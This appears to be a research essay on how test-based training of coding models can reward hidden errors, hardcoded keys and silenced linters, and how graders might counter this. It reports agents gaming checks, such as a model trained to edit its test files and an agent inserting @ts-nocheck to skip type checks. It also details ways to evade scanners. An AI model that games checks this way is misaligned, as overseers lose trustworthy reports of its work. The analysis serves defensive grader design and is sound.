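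On 100 short Python tasks, the share of answers with `try`/`except` was near the same end of the scale at all four checkpoints, so this part of the training did not turn a rare habit into a common one. But the first checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the share may have increased earlier. Short functions also rarely use a network or database that could fail.

The same researchers found an indirect way that training could affect coding style. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred fallbacks and users preferred code that fails at once, while in the other's, these preferences were reversed. They repeated this with two other style choices, and with other parties in place of the users. Averaged over the three choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the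 grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. If a model believes that graders like code that never crashes, further training may therefore make it more likely to write such code. The experiment doesn't show that o3 believed this before the researchers intervened.

Another of their comparisons shows that training on test results does not always produce this habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded the model Kimi K2.5 for passing unit tests until it learned to edit the test files. On one programming task, copies of both the original and the trained model almost never wrote `try`/`except`. However, a model that can edit its tests has little need to hide errors to pass them.

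Ordinary tests may also reward hiding errors less than it seems, because an error handler can help an attempt pass only if it runs during a test. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) checked which agent-written lines were run by tests in 1,664 Python and 213 Java pull requests that projects had accepted. The tests missed 81.0% of the Python lines classed as try-catch code and 86.0% of the Java ones, although there were only 43 such lines in Java. By comparison, they missed 63.1% of simple assignments in Python and 16.1% in Java. They also missed most statements that raise exceptions, 82.3% in Python and 67.5% in Java.

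The pass rates in *ParanoiaEval* support this. Of the runs with any needless precaution, 92.7% passed the tests. The overall pass rate implies that about 94.5% of the other runs passed, so the precautions gave no advantage. But this comparison mixes runs from different models, and these are finished models that solve about nine tasks in ten, which leaves few mistakes for a handler to hide. Early in training, many more attempts contain mistakes such as a misspelled table name, so *f* would be higher and a handler could help more.

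Several other explanations could account for the habit, alone or together with test-based training:

- **Human raters.** People who compared answers during training may have preferred code that looked careful. Luo and colleagues asked 20 developers to rate runs that had passed the tests. They would have accepted 38% of those with needless precautions as they stood, against 78% of the others. But these developers judged maintainability, running time and the corrections needed. A rater who only skims an answer might prefer the extra handlers.
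- **Code in the training data.** Much of the code that models first learn from may contain defensive patterns, in tutorials or in large production systems. Karpathy's interview gives this some support. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says agents do well on code that is common on the internet, and that nanochat is unusual. Copying common patterns could explain why they kept adding production code to it. It does not easily explain a fourfold gap between two Claude models, unless their training data differed greatly.
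- **Prompts.** Users often ask for robust code, and a model may take this as a request to catch everything. The *ParanoiaEval* tasks contained no such wording, and the precautions appeared anyway. The models did run inside Claude Code and Codex, which add instructions of their own.

Test-based training remains a plausible cause of the habit of hiding errors, because code that hides an error can still pass tests that check that it runs but not what it returns. The evidence doesn't show how much of the habit such training explains.

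### Tests that make something fail

A fault-injection test causes a failure on purpose and checks what the program does. For the price function, the test author can write a stand-in for the database, here called `BrokenConnection`, whose every query raises an exception:

```python
def test_lost_connection():
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        get_price(BrokenConnection(), 17)
```

The test passes only if an exception leaves the function, so the version that returns 0 fails. The guarded operation now fails in every attempt, so *f* = 1, and no attempt that hides the error can pass, so *g* = 0. If 60% of the attempts that let the error through pass all the tests, hiding it lowers the pass rate by 60 percentage points. Training then discourages the habit, as long as some attempts in the group don't have it.

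This test is too loose by itself, because a function that always raises an exception would pass, so it has to accompany the ordinary tests of real prices. It can also be too strict, because it would reject a good solution that returns an explicit "price unavailable" result, which the invoice code recognises and reports. A better test would try to create a whole invoice while the connection is broken and check that no invoice with a wrong total goes out, which could be passed either by raising an exception or by returning the explicit result.

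Such tests take little time to run, because a stand-in can fail immediately. If the shop depends on a database and a rate service, and each can be unreachable, be slow or return nonsense, six more tests cover every case. Most of the effort goes into deciding what should happen in each case.

The author also writes the hidden tests before seeing any attempt, so the tests can inject faults only at points that every solution must use, such as the database connection or the incoming order. A test that sends an order without a currency would expose the `getattr` default described earlier, but the tests could still miss an invented default for a value that one attempt computes internally.

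Catching an error is often right. A program can retry a request that timed out, or close a file before passing the exception on. A web server should catch a failure in one customer's request so it can show that customer an error page and keep serving the others. The shop could even use yesterday's exchange rate if the owner has agreed to it and the invoice gives the date of the rate. In each case the code responds suitably to the failure, and nobody mistakes the result for a normal one.

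Graders need tests for these cases too, or training could produce models that never catch anything. For example, a test could make the first request to the rate service time out and the second succeed, and require the function to return the rate. Needless guards are harder to penalise by injecting faults, because a guard against a failure that cannot happen never runs, and injecting that failure would make the guard useful.

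## Passwords and API keys written into the code

A test can expose a swallowed error by making something fail. A hardcoded credential, meaning a password, token or API key written directly into the source code, usually has no effect on tests at all. The shop's function could get its key from either of these lines:

```python
key = "k7Qm2xT9cWb4"              # hardcoded
key = os.environ["RATE_API_KEY"]  # read when the program runs
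```

Anyone who can read the hardcoded key can send requests at the shop's expense. With a hardcoded database password, they could read the customers' orders. Programmers also copy source code to laptops, test servers and hosting services such as GitHub. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) points out that these copies may have weaker protection than a private key normally gets. Using GitHub's method of rating weaknesses, the paper scores hardcoded credentials at 9.8 out of 10, or critical.

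Deleting a key from the code later doesn't make it safe, because the repository's history keeps the earlier version. The owner has to cancel the key with the provider and get a new one, and many owners never do. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting leaked secrets, retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026.

The safer line reads an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The owner sets the real key on the shop's server, and a programmer can use a separate test key on a laptop. The value can come from a file, often named `.env`, that is kept out of the repository and readable only by the people who need it. If the variable isn't set, the line raises an exception that names it.

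### One task in three sandboxes

Whether training discourages hardcoded keys depends on how the task's author set up the sandbox. Take eight attempts at the exchange-rate task. Four read the key from the variable, and four have a key typed into the code. The model has no real key to type, so it makes one up, such as `your_api_key`. This key works because the stand-in service sends the same reply whatever key it receives. In each set of four, one attempt fails because it mixes up the currency codes.

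| Sandbox | Passes with a literal key | Passes reading the variable | Net push on the literal key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable missing | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +3.1 |
| Variable set | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Variable set, and a secret scanner must find nothing | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −3.1 |

If the variable is missing, every attempt that reads it crashes, and training favours the literal key even more strongly than it favoured the made-up exchange rate in the earlier example. A task builder would notice the fault when running the reference solution if that solution reads the same variable. But the reference solution is the shop's own patch, which might take the key from a settings file that the tests replace with a dummy. It would then pass, while attempts that use an environment variable would fail for a reason that isn't in the task description. This is the same problem as the unstated name `get_rate`,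 except that the hidden requirement is in the sandbox instead of the tests.

An agent that sees its program crash may also settle on a compromise:

```python
key = os.environ.get("RATE_API_KEY", "k7Qm2xT9cWb4")
```

This code reads the variable if it exists and otherwise uses the literal, so it passes either way, but the key is still in the source.

If the variable is set, both kinds of attempt pass equally often, and nothing discourages the literal key. The task's author could improve on this with an ordinary test. The sandbox would set the variable to a new random string for each run, and the stand-in would reject any request without that string, so code that used only a literal key would fail. The test would be fair only if the task description named the variable. The compromise above would still pass, because its default would never be used.

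Finding a key left in the code requires a tool that reads the source, such as a secret scanner, which searches files for strings that look like credentials. The author can make the scanner a gate, a condition that an attempt must meet before it earns any score, much as some researchers use security scanners in training rewards. An attempt with a key in its code then earns nothing, but only if the scanner detects the key. Suppose that all eight attempts work, four read the variable, three have the key in a Python file, and one has it in a settings file that the scanner skips. Five attempts pass, and the one with the key in the settings file gets an advantage of +0.77, the same as each attempt that reads the variable. Splitting the key into two strings that the program joins could have the same effect. Because training strengthens whatever passes, the model can learn such habits without intending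 to evade the scanner.

### How often models write credentials into code

The most detailed counts come from Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, ten unfinished programs in each of four languages. Each model completed each program ten times, for a total of 2,000 completions. They checked these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer for security flaws. Hardcoded credentials made up 7.2% of CodeQL's findings in Python, 17.7% in JavaScript, 18.5% in Go and 27.8% in Java.

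These figures are shares of the weaknesses found, not of the programs. A language can have a high share because its programs have few other weaknesses, so Java programs do not necessarily contain passwords four times as often as Python ones. The researchers also counted each type of weakness at most once per scenario, however many completions had it. They chose the scenarios to invite security mistakes, and designed one to elicit this defect.

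Many of the credentials were placeholders. In registration and login scenarios, GPT-4.1 connected to a database with the password `yourpassword` in Python and `your_mysql_password` in JavaScript. Nobody can break into anything with these strings, but the code shows the user where to type the real password. One of o4-mini's Java programs includes a comment with instructions to change the settings to match the user's own database. A user who follows them leaves a real password exposed in the code. Adding a list of security rules to the prompt reduced hardcoded credentials by no more than half.

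Morkonda and colleagues ran 81 Python prompts through seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and found 995 weaknesses in the 567 programs produced. Of these weaknesses, 82 (8.2%) were hardcoded credentials, so at most 14.5% of the programs had one, and fewer if some had several. Many were keys that a web application uses to sign its session cookies, the small files that keep a visitor logged in. The number of credentials ranged from none in the programs from Amazon's CodeWhisperer to 24 in Gemini's 81 programs.

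GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43% over the same period, so secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

The 1.5% matches 28.65 million secrets divided by about 1.94 billion commits, so it appears to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, and a single commit can contain several. If people commit larger changes when they work with an agent, the rate would rise even if each line of code were just as safe. Projects built with Claude Code may also connect to more paid services and need more keys. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the problem, but it also notes that developers decide what to accept and publish,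 and can override a warning. Users will often have supplied the working keys themselves. The comparison measures people and tools together, and doesn't isolate the model's habits.

### Code that works but is not secure

Hardcoded credentials are one example of code that works but is not secure. Several benchmarks measure this wider problem by running both functional and security tests on the same program.

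*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 small tasks covering 31 types of weakness in five languages. Each comes with a secure solution and at least one insecure solution that still passes the functional tests. The security tests observe what the program does, for example whether it hangs on a malicious input, rather than using a static analyzer, which can misjudge code. Peng and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule for checking web addresses that misses insecure code differing slightly from the expected pattern and flags a secure version. GPT-4o's programs worked 80.8% of the time, but only 50.2% were both working and secure.

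SafeCoder, a method of training models on secure code, had appeared to make a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model safer without making it less capable, but its developers had measured security and function on different tasks. On *CWEval*, which tests both on the same task, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code. A training score based only on leaked keys would also reward avoidance, because an empty patch contains no keys.

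*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on whole web backends, the part of an application that runs on the server, rather than on single functions. It has 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios and checks security by attacking the finished application. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of its programs to work. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs that each model wrote.

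*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks built from security mistakes that programmers made and later repaired in real repositories. For each task, the researchers took the version just before the repair and removed the flawed feature. An agent then had to write the feature again from a description that did not mention the flaw. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The results therefore show how agents handle tasks where the functional tests miss a known security mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how much everyday code is insecure.

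The agent program SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote code that worked for 57.0% of the tasks and code that both worked and was secure for 11.8%. In one task from Django, its password check returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could work out which usernames existed by measuring the difference in response time. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the secure share of tasks only to 15.1%.

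Later scores come from Endor Labs, a security company that runs agents on an earlier 200-task version of SusVibes and instructs them to follow security best practices. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the company leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could guess, and gives no credit for fixes that a model remembered or looked up. The table combines runs from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the scores in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

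| Date | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

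Models have improved on both measures, but more than half of the working patches still fail the security tests. The measures are only loosely connected. In the two Cursor runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 solved the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure solutions. A pass/fail score based on functional tests would have been the same for both.

These benchmarks look mainly for flaws in what a program does, and a key in the source is often not that kind of flaw.

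### When test feedback makes a program easier to attack

If tests measure only function, working to satisfy them might make code less secure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, offer some evidence. They asked 15 models to write four kinds of network software and then attacked the results. Each model worked under three conditions:

- a functional specification, with one attempt and no way to run the code;
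- the same specification with functional tests to run, and up to three rounds of repair;
- the tests and repairs, plus a full list of security requirements.

One of the programs was an HTTP forwarder, which passes web requests on to another server. The attacks on it used requests with conflicting or malformed length information, which can let an attacker smuggle a second request past the forwarder. When the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote forwarders without tests, 25% of the attacks succeeded. With tests, 42% succeeded, and with both tests and security requirements, 25% did. The forwarders written with test feedback passed all their functional tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent can introduce new weaknesses while repairing the code to pass the tests.

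The percentages represent only 3, 5 and 3 successes out of 12, because three forwarders faced four attacks each. If the tests had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 5 about two times in three.

In the same study, models also wrote programs that reassemble large internet messages from the fragments they travel in. These programs have to reject overlapping fragments, because an attacker can use them to disguise a message's contents. Without tests, no more than 9% of attacks succeeded against any model's reassembly programs. With test feedback, Kimi-2.6's programs passed every functional test, but 22 of the 25 attacks that gave a clear result succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the instructions listed the rule against them. With the full security requirements, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

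This is too large to be explained by chance in the attacks, but it comes from three programs by one model. Across all the models, the median attack success rate on reassembly fell from 2% without tests to 0% with them, and on HTTP it was 0% under all three conditions. Test feedback made a few programs much weaker and left the typical one about as secure as before. The models received this feedback while writing a program, and nobody trained them on the results. The study shows that an agent can sacrifice security to pass tests within one attempt, but not that reinforcement learning makes this a habit.

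### Imitation or training

Reinforcement learning may strengthen the habit of hardcoding credentials, because code with a literal key passes tests in sandboxes where the environment variable that should hold the key is missing. A simpler explanation is that models copy the habit from tutorials and public code, and training never penalises it.

The placeholders suggest that the habit comes from imitation. A string such as `your_mysql_password` reads like a line from a tutorial, and a test that accepts any key wouldn't reward that wording over another. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also suggest that credentials in public repositories ended up in the training data. Official instructions can also teach the habit. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, often recommend pasting API keys straight into configuration files.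 It found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were confirmed as working.

Examples can also change how a model writes code. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues trained four of their models on 54 secure examples per language, the combined severity of the weaknesses fell by 76–83% on average. But the examples covered the same ten scenarios as the test, and the figure includes every type of weakness, so the result doesn't show that a few examples would stop models from hardcoding credentials in general.

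Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that ignorance is unlikely to be the cause. They asked models which security checks are needed in a DNS resolver, the program that looks up the network address behind a website's name. Of the 14 models that managed to write a resolver, 13 named a check in which the resolver varies the capital letters in its query and rejects replies that don't repeat them, but none of their 42 programs included it. When the researchers added the check to the specification, the corresponding attack succeeded 34% of the time instead of always. Models may likewise know that keys belong outside the source code and still write them there unless asked not to. This fits either explanation, since neither tutorials nor functional tests do much to discourage the habit.

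Comparisons between released models give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning makes security worse overall. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, wrote programs with weaknesses less often than the general-purpose GPT-4.1 in all four languages, although in JavaScript the difference was only 89% against 90%. On SusVibes, the share of working patches that were secure tripled during 2026. But Zhao and colleagues found that, on tasks all their models had solved, Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure less often than those of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.4% against 30.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent program, so this comparison covers few cases. Successive models also differ in their text data, their size and probably much else, and labs may already include security in some training scores.

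For now, imitation without a penalty explains the evidence with fewer assumptions. The reinforcement explanation also requires that training sandboxes often lack the variable, and none of these studies examined training sandboxes. The KwaiKAT Team found sandbox faults that make missing variables plausible, but it did not report any missing variables.

A controlled experiment could decide between the two. Researchers would start with a model that has not had reinforcement learning and train three copies on the same tasks, one in each sandbox in the table. Before and after training, they would give every copy new tasks that need a credential and measure the share of programs with a literal key, counting placeholders and working keys separately. If missing variables cause the habit, the share should rise in the copy trained without the variable and stay lower in the copy trained with it. The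 copy with the variable set is an essential control because plain GRPO can make an already common style more common even when it brings no advantage. If only the missing variable matters, repairing sandboxes would be enough to stop the increase, but removing a habit the model already had would still require a penalty.

A lab could run a secret scanner over the code from past attempts and compare the pass rates of attempts with and without a literal key on each task. This would require no new training, because the lab already has the code and score of every attempt. Tasks where attempts with a literal key pass more often would be the ones to inspect. The lab could then rerun the same finished attempts with the environment variable set, to see how much of the difference came from the sandbox and how much from other differences between the attempts.

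## Linters and type checkers that are switched off

A secret scanner, a linter or a type checker can find faults that no test reveals, which is a reason to add one to the score. Nearly all of these tools can be switched off, because programmers sometimes need to overrule them. Unlike hidden tests, which are kept outside the model's working environment, the off switches are in the files that the model edits.

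### Four ways to silence a checker

Suppose the shop wants each invoice in the currency of the customer's country, and some old customer records have no country. A model writes this function:

```python
def invoice_currency(customer: Customer) -> str:
    return customer.country.currency
```

The definition of `Customer` allows `country` to be `None`, Python's value for missing data, so mypy reports that `None` has no `currency`. The warning is correct, because the function crashes for every customer without a country. The function still passes its tests if they use only customers who have one.

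To fix the fault, the model has to decide what should happen to the other customers. It could stop the invoice with a clear message:

```python
    if customer.country is None:
        raise ValueError("customer has no country")
    return customer.country.currency
```

Silencing the warning takes no such decision:

```python
    return customer.country.currency  # type: ignore
```

The text after the `#` is a suppression comment, which tells an analyzer to ignore a line or a file. Python skips comments when it runs a program, so the function crashes exactly as before. In TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared types, the equivalent goes on the line above:

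```typescript
// @ts-ignore
return customer.country.currency;
```

Other switches reach further than one line.

| Reach | Python, checked by Mypy | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| One line | `# type: ignore` | `// @ts-ignore` |
| One file | `# mypy: ignore-errors` | `// @ts-nocheck` |
| The whole project | `ignore_errors = True` in `mypy.ini` | `"strict": false` in `tsconfig.json` |
| One value, wherever it goes | the type `Any` | the type `any` |

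Setting `"strict"` to false turns off a group of TypeScript's checks, including the one for missing values. Loose types have a similar effect without a suppression comment. If a function declares its argument as `customer: Any`, Mypy accepts every operation on it, because the value could be of any type. TypeScript programmers can also write `customer.country!.currency`, using the exclamation mark to assert that the country is never missing.

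Linters and security scanners have their own markers. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter*, which documents a tool that searches for them, lists `# noqa`, `# pylint: disable` and `# nosec` for Python and `eslint-disable` for JavaScript. In one of its examples, a line passes text to the operating system's command shell, which an attacker might exploit, and a `# nosec` at the end stops the scanner Bandit from reporting it.

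### How adding a checker rewards silence

A comment that switches off a linter or type checker cannot change a test result, so a score based only on tests does not reward it. If the score also counts the checker's warnings, the comment can raise the score by suppressing them.

Suppose 60% of the attempts that leave the faulty line alone pass the tests. Adding a comment doesn't change that figure. Suppose also that only 50% of the attempts with a real fix pass, because a fix changes the program's behaviour and can go wrong. For instance, an attempt might make the country compulsory for all customers, which would break old invoice tests whose sample customers have no country.

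| What earns the point | Leave the warning | Silence it | Fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| The tests pass and the checker reports nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| The same, but the checker disregards suppressions | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Once the checker's result counts toward the reward, leaving the warning gets no reward, and silencing it gets the most reward on average. If the three kinds of attempt start out equally common, fixing also becomes more common at first, because it gets more reward than leaving the warning. Later, fixing and silencing compete with each other. In a group of 20 attempts, ten that silence the warning and ten that fix it, six of the silencing attempts and five of the fixing attempts pass, and the net push on silencing is +1.0.

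A 10-point advantage is a fifth of the exchange-rate fallback's, so by the selection rule silencing spreads about five times more slowly. It still spreads, and the shop ends up worse off than with no checker in the score, because the model has learned to suppress a warning that the shop's programmers could previously have seen by running Mypy themselves.

The pressure to silence a warning depends on how risky the fix is. Deleting an unused import hardly ever breaks anything, so a model gains little by suppressing that warning. Fixing a design flaw may take changes in several files, so a suppression comment saves the most work there.

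A checker can also affect the score when nobody intended it to. Many TypeScript projects run the type checker before their tests, and a type error stops the tests from starting. If a task builder reuses such a project's test command, code must pass the type checker before it can be tested, and the task keeps whatever ways the project allows of turning the checker off.

### What is known about how often agents do it

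No published study counts suppression comments in agent-written pull requests, and no AI company has reported how often its models disable linters during training. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides the closest count, which is of loose types. It examined 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used the exclamation mark and other assertions that overrule the type checker more often than people did. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub's Copilot removed more than it added.

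These are counts per request, so some of the ninefold gap may exist because agents made larger changes. Their requests also contained more kinds of advanced type features, averaging between 5.5 and 6.7, compared with 2.7 for people. The gap of 1.92 is also only about a third of the standard deviation, so a few requests full of `any` could account for much of it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. However, they looked only at finished pull requests, and human code contains many examples that agents could imitate. In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) found 79,735 violations of a linter's rule against `any` in 305 TypeScript projects, about 261 per project. Projects that used `any` more often had somewhat more code smells (patterns that suggest poor design), with a correlation of 0.26, but bug fixes did not make up a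 larger share of their commits.

Reviewers may be accepting code with loose types. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, a difference Lee and colleagues find surprising. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of the human ones, which leaves nearly three quarters of the human requests without a decision. Among the requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones.

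Records of real coding sessions give some idea of how often agents silence checks outright. The research organisation Transluce had a judge model read 8,600 sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). In 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, the agent weakened a check on its own work without permission and in a way the judge rated severe. This category includes loosening a linter's settings, skipping tests and merging unreviewed code, and Transluce doesn't give separate figures for them. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, whose sessions had explicit review rules that the agent could break.

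The bar for "severe" was also high. Skipping a check on a branch that people would still review usually didn't meet it, so a stray `# noqa` would rarely show up in the 1.9%. In one clear case that Transluce describes in detail, an agent wrote a loop that put `@ts-nocheck` at the top of TypeScript files in two directories. In its reasoning, the agent listed two options for these test files, fixing all the errors or skipping the type check, and it chose the second to get past the problem quickly.

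None of this shows that reinforcement learning is the cause. The closest evidence from training is Redwood Research's Kimi model, which learned to edit its test files. A controlled experiment like the one for hardcoded keys could test the claim about checkers by training two copies of a model and including a type checker in the score for only one. If the argument from the 60% and 50% pass rates is right, that copy should silence the checker more often as training continues, while the other copy's rate should stay roughly level.

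### Why a ban on suppression fails

Suppressing a warning is sometimes the right choice, as when an analyzer raises a false alarm. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) gives other good reasons: a rule may be needlessly strict, or the code may be older than the rule. Without suppressions, a team could not introduce a new rule into an old project gradually. Scoring every attempt that contains a suppression as zero would be the simplest response, but it would penalize these legitimate uses.

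*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a false alarm in a Java project. SonarQube, a static analyzer, reported that a private field was unused and advised deleting it. But the Lombok library generated code during the build that used the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

CodeCureAgent, the system they built, suppresses such warnings on purpose. It uses GPT-4.1 mini and handles one warning at a time. An agent reads the documentation of the rule, searches the project, and answers three questions:

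- Does the rule really apply to this code?
- Might the developer have broken it deliberately?
- Is there a fix that leaves working features intact?

The agent then decides whether the warning is valid. A second agent changes the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't. The second agent is instructed to prefer a comment on a single line, because a marker on a whole class could also hide faults in code added later. In one case it added the comment `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion`, because SonarQube had flagged two arguments in reverse order in a function meant to reverse a comparison. Finally, a program builds the project, runs SonarQube again to check that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests.

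Of 1,000 warnings from 106 projects, the agent judged 304 to be false alarms. One of the researchers checked 291 verdicts by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the data, and found 91.8% of them correct. The agent was right about 186 of the 191 warnings it called valid, but only 81 of the 100 it called false alarms. The other 19 were valid warnings that it silenced, about 9% of all the valid warnings in the sample. In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the verdict contradicted information already available to the model. In nine others, the rule's documentation was poor or imprecise.

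By the same hand count, 86 of the 291 warnings, or 30%, were false alarms. The share in everyday work could be quite different, because the sample weights rare and common rules equally. Even so, a score function that allowed no suppressions would have been wrong in a large minority of these cases.

The final checks in CodeCureAgent also did little to stop wrong suppressions. They passed 303 of the 304 suppressions, including at least 18 of the 19 mistaken ones. Real fixes passed slightly less often, at 665 of 696. A lab that used these checks as a score function would reward suppressions about four percentage points more often than fixes. The two groups of warnings differ, and nobody trained the model on the results, but the gap is in the same direction as the one between 60% and 50%.

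Penalizing suppressions instead of banning them has the same problem. Suppose each suppression lowers the score by *c* points. Silencing a warning about a real fault then scores 0.6 − *c* on average and fixing the fault scores 0.5, so fixing it scores higher if *c* is more than 0.1. But if the warning is a false alarm and the two pass rates are the same, a penalty above 0.1 rewards rewriting correct code until the warning goes away, when a suppression comment would have been better. The score function cannot treat the two cases differently unless it includes a check on whether the warning is valid.

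In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied how human developers suppress warnings and found that false alarms explained only a minor share of suppressions. Many of the others added technical debt. Training on such code would often expose a model to suppressions used to put off work.

### Clean reports from silenced tools

Specialised security tools can have the same weakness. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, October 2026) examined 12 open-source programs that use a language model to search code for security flaws. A harness is the software around the model, which selects the code, often runs ordinary analyzers, and writes the report. Evron identified 13 points at which a harness can lose a real flaw, however capable the model is, and one is the suppression comment. Two of the 12 harnesses ran an analyzer that applied suppression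 comments in the scanned code, though one did so only in an optional scan. The report mentioned neither the suppression nor the number of findings removed.

Evron maintains two of the harnesses, including the one with the optional scan, and chose the rest as illustrations. The study doesn't measure how often suppressed flaws occur in real projects, and several maintainers fixed problems before it came out. It does show that a comment can make a tool suppress a flaw without anyone noticing. Evron advises users to read a clean report as "no finding was produced", which could mean that the code is sound, that the model missed the flaw, or that the flaw was dropped before the report. A training score that rewards clean reports would reward all three cases.

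### Countermeasures and their limits

Changes to the configuration are the easiest to block. The grader can run the checker with its own copy of the settings, stored outside the sandbox like hidden tests, so that turning off `"strict"` does not improve the score. The model can still silence the checker with comments or loose types, and the grader's settings must still suit the project. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that has a good reason to loosen them. A model adds types to a piece of code, Mypy checks the result, and the pipeline either accepts it or returns the errors to the model for repair. The pipeline sets Mypy to ignore missing imports because a fragment may refer to code elsewhere in the project that the checker cannot see. Mypy then treats everything from those imports as `Any`, which removes the false alarms but also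 hides any real mistakes in how the fragment uses the imported code.

A grader can also make the checker ignore suppression comments. Bandit and the JavaScript linter ESLint both have an option for this, and the grader can delete the comments from a copy of the code before running other tools. The bottom row of the pass-rate table then applies, and only fixing the code is rewarded. But false alarms now count against correct code. The project's old suppressions also stop working, so an attempt could lose its score over a line that a person wrote years ago.

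The grader should compare the code before and after the attempt and penalise only new warnings and new suppressions. CodeCureAgent does something similar for warnings by matching lines in the old file to lines in the new one. However, if an agent deletes a line with a warning and puts it back elsewhere, the warning counts as new. A more serious problem is that an old suppression can cover new code. If a file already begins with `@ts-nocheck`, a model can put a faulty function there without adding a suppression.

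Some tools accept a suppression only if it comes with a written reason. Thai-lint requires one for each marker so that AI assistants cannot silently bypass a check. React Doctor's *ts escape hatch* rule for TypeScript reports every `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-nocheck`, and any `@ts-expect-error` without an explanation. `@ts-expect-error` hides an error on the next line but produces a new error if there is nothing to hide, so programmers find out when they no longer need it. Because `@ts-ignore` never produces this error, the *noTsIgnore* rule in Biome, another linter, warns against it by default.

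A written reason for switching off a check helps a human reviewer, who can reject a bad explanation. It adds little to an automatic score, because React Doctor's rule exempts any explanatory text, even "Needed for the build". Training would favour whatever wording the rule accepts, whether or not it is true.

Abramov describes a stricter rule that Facebook once used, which allowed most suppressions but reported any attempt to suppress certain dangerous warnings. A determined programmer could suppress that rule too, and Abramov leaves such cases to code review. A training run has no reviewer, but the grader can catch these cases by searching the text of the patch for forbidden markers, using a program that the markers can't switch off. Somebody still has to choose which warnings to treat as dangerous, preferably ones that rarely raise false alarms.

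Loose types are harder to police, because no marker identifies them and they have many proper uses. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compares SALT and AIDER, two methods that use language models to fill in missing types in Python programs. Both produced similar numbers of type-related alarms in Mypy-style checks, but across three models AIDER wrote 82.3% more bare `Any` types than SALT. A score based on the number of alarms would have rated them about equal. Counting `Any` as well would expose the difference, but it would also penalise functions that really do accept any value.

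The grader's builder can test its rules before training starts. Evron recommends changing scanned code in ways that don't affect its behaviour, such as adding comments or renaming files, and checking that the findings stay the same. For a training task, the builder could take a patch with a known fault, try each way of switching off the checks in turn, and confirm that the score never rises.

This catches only the switches that the builder thinks of. An attempt can avoid a warning by leaving out the code that would cause it, or by rewriting the line in a form that the checker cannot follow:

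```python
    return getattr(customer.country, "currency", "USD")
```

Mypy accepts this version, which contains no suppression comment, no changed setting and no visible `Any`. Customers with no country recorded now get invoices in dollars, and nothing reports an error.

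## Passing patches judged by maintainers and by later changes

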